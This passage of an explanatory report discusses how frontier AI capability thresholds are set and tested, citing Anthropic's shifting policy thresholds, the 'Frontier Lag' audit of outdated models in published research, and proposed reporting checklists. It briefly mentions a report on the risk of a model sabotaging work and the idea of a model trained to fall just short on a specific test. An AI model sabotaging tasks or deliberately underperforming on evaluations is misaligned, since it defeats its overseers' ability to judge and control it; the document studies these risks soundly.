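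Other thresholds are stated in words, such as one for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risks are under control, and admits that people may disagree about what makes an argument good. The main text doesn't set an elicitation method, number of attempts or numerical margin.

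An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more exact, calling for a margin, or "buffer", that covered a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) explains that it couldn't establish this buffer in one domain because existing techniques didn't allow confident predictions. Some of its tests in 2024 had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as choosing the best of several attempts. A later version let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but gave no number for that distance.

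By February 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold then in force for AI research, but reported that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a prudent step in case the judgement was wrong.

Vague thresholds have an advantage, because a developer can't evade them by training a model to fall just short on one particular test. But a developer under commercial pressure can also interpret them in its own favor. One remedy is to keep the broad wording and add a specific test that is enough to meet the threshold if the model passes. For hacking, a developer could commit to treating a model as Critical if it produces a working exploit for any three of ten named systems within 1,000 attempts at each. A model that failed this test could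 still count as Critical under the broad wording.

### Which model and settings a verdict covers

Even a careful verdict can mislead readers who apply it to untested models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for this problem in research on how well language models do in medicine, law, coding, education and science. From 112,303 records, they selected 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of that paper's tests.

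The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure covers the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap. Most papers don't report when the tests took place, so the researchers usually assumed 180 days before publication. The median paper's best model was behind whichever delay they assumed, but the size of the gap depends heavily on that choice. Assuming no delay gives a gap of 14.84 points, and assuming a year gives 3.83. In the 746 usable papers that did state a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

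The researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about AI in general, not just the models tested. A language model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected its errors using a sample that two people had coded. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year.

Many papers also left out settings that can change the result. Of the 524 papers that covered reasoning models and had full text available, only 111 (21.2%) stated whether reasoning was switched on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

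Testing an outdated model weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones. If an old model diagnoses a disease well, then some AI system can do so, but if it diagnoses badly, that is only weak evidence about newer models and doesn't show that AI can't diagnose the disease. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best available, but found no clear difference. They didn't repeat any of the tests, so their audit doesn't show how many published conclusions are wrong.

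### What to report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test existing models. It adds seven kinds of detail to existing reporting guidelines: the exact model version, the date of the test, the reasoning mode, tool access, the scaffold, the prompting strategy and the sampling settings. They want journals to enforce the checklist, and they want funders to make disclosure a condition of grants and to provide access to models.

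A checklist can't ensure that authors chose good settings, and it needs enforcement because authors may fill in only the easy items. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% dealt with the randomness of the answers.

Jo and Wilson's proposed Evaluation Card covers the reasoning from scores to capability. It has four headings: what a higher score means, whether the tasks share underlying skills, which sources of variation the tester averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories of capability. The checklist and the card work well together, but the card has no heading for the threshold or the consequences of error, which a verdict also needs. A combined report for the bug-fixing test might begin like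 this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | One dated version, tested in December 2026 |
| Settings | Reasoning on, terminal without internet, one prompt chosen on other bugs, temperature 1, up to 500,000 tokens |
| Meaning of the score | Share of such bugs that the model fixes in one attempt |
| Structure of the tasks | 40 projects with five bugs each, half of the bugs in a single file |
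| Variation | Averaged over bugs and projects, with the prompt and budget held fixed |
| Check under another theory | Separate estimates for finding the fault and writing the fix |
| Bar and costs | 80%, because a wrong fix costs four times what a correct one saves. The whole 95% interval must clear the bar |
| Result | 86%, with an interval of 79% to 93%. Not established at the agreed level |

Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, which developers need to run quickly and often. They reply that stating assumptions needn't slow anyone down, and that it keeps others from misreading the scores when they reuse them. The objection has some merit for a team that compares versions of its own model every day, since everyone involved already knows the settings. It is much weaker once the team publishes a score, because a doctor or regulator who reads that a model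 "can" do something can't tell which model was tested, under what conditions, or how often it succeeded unless the team says so.
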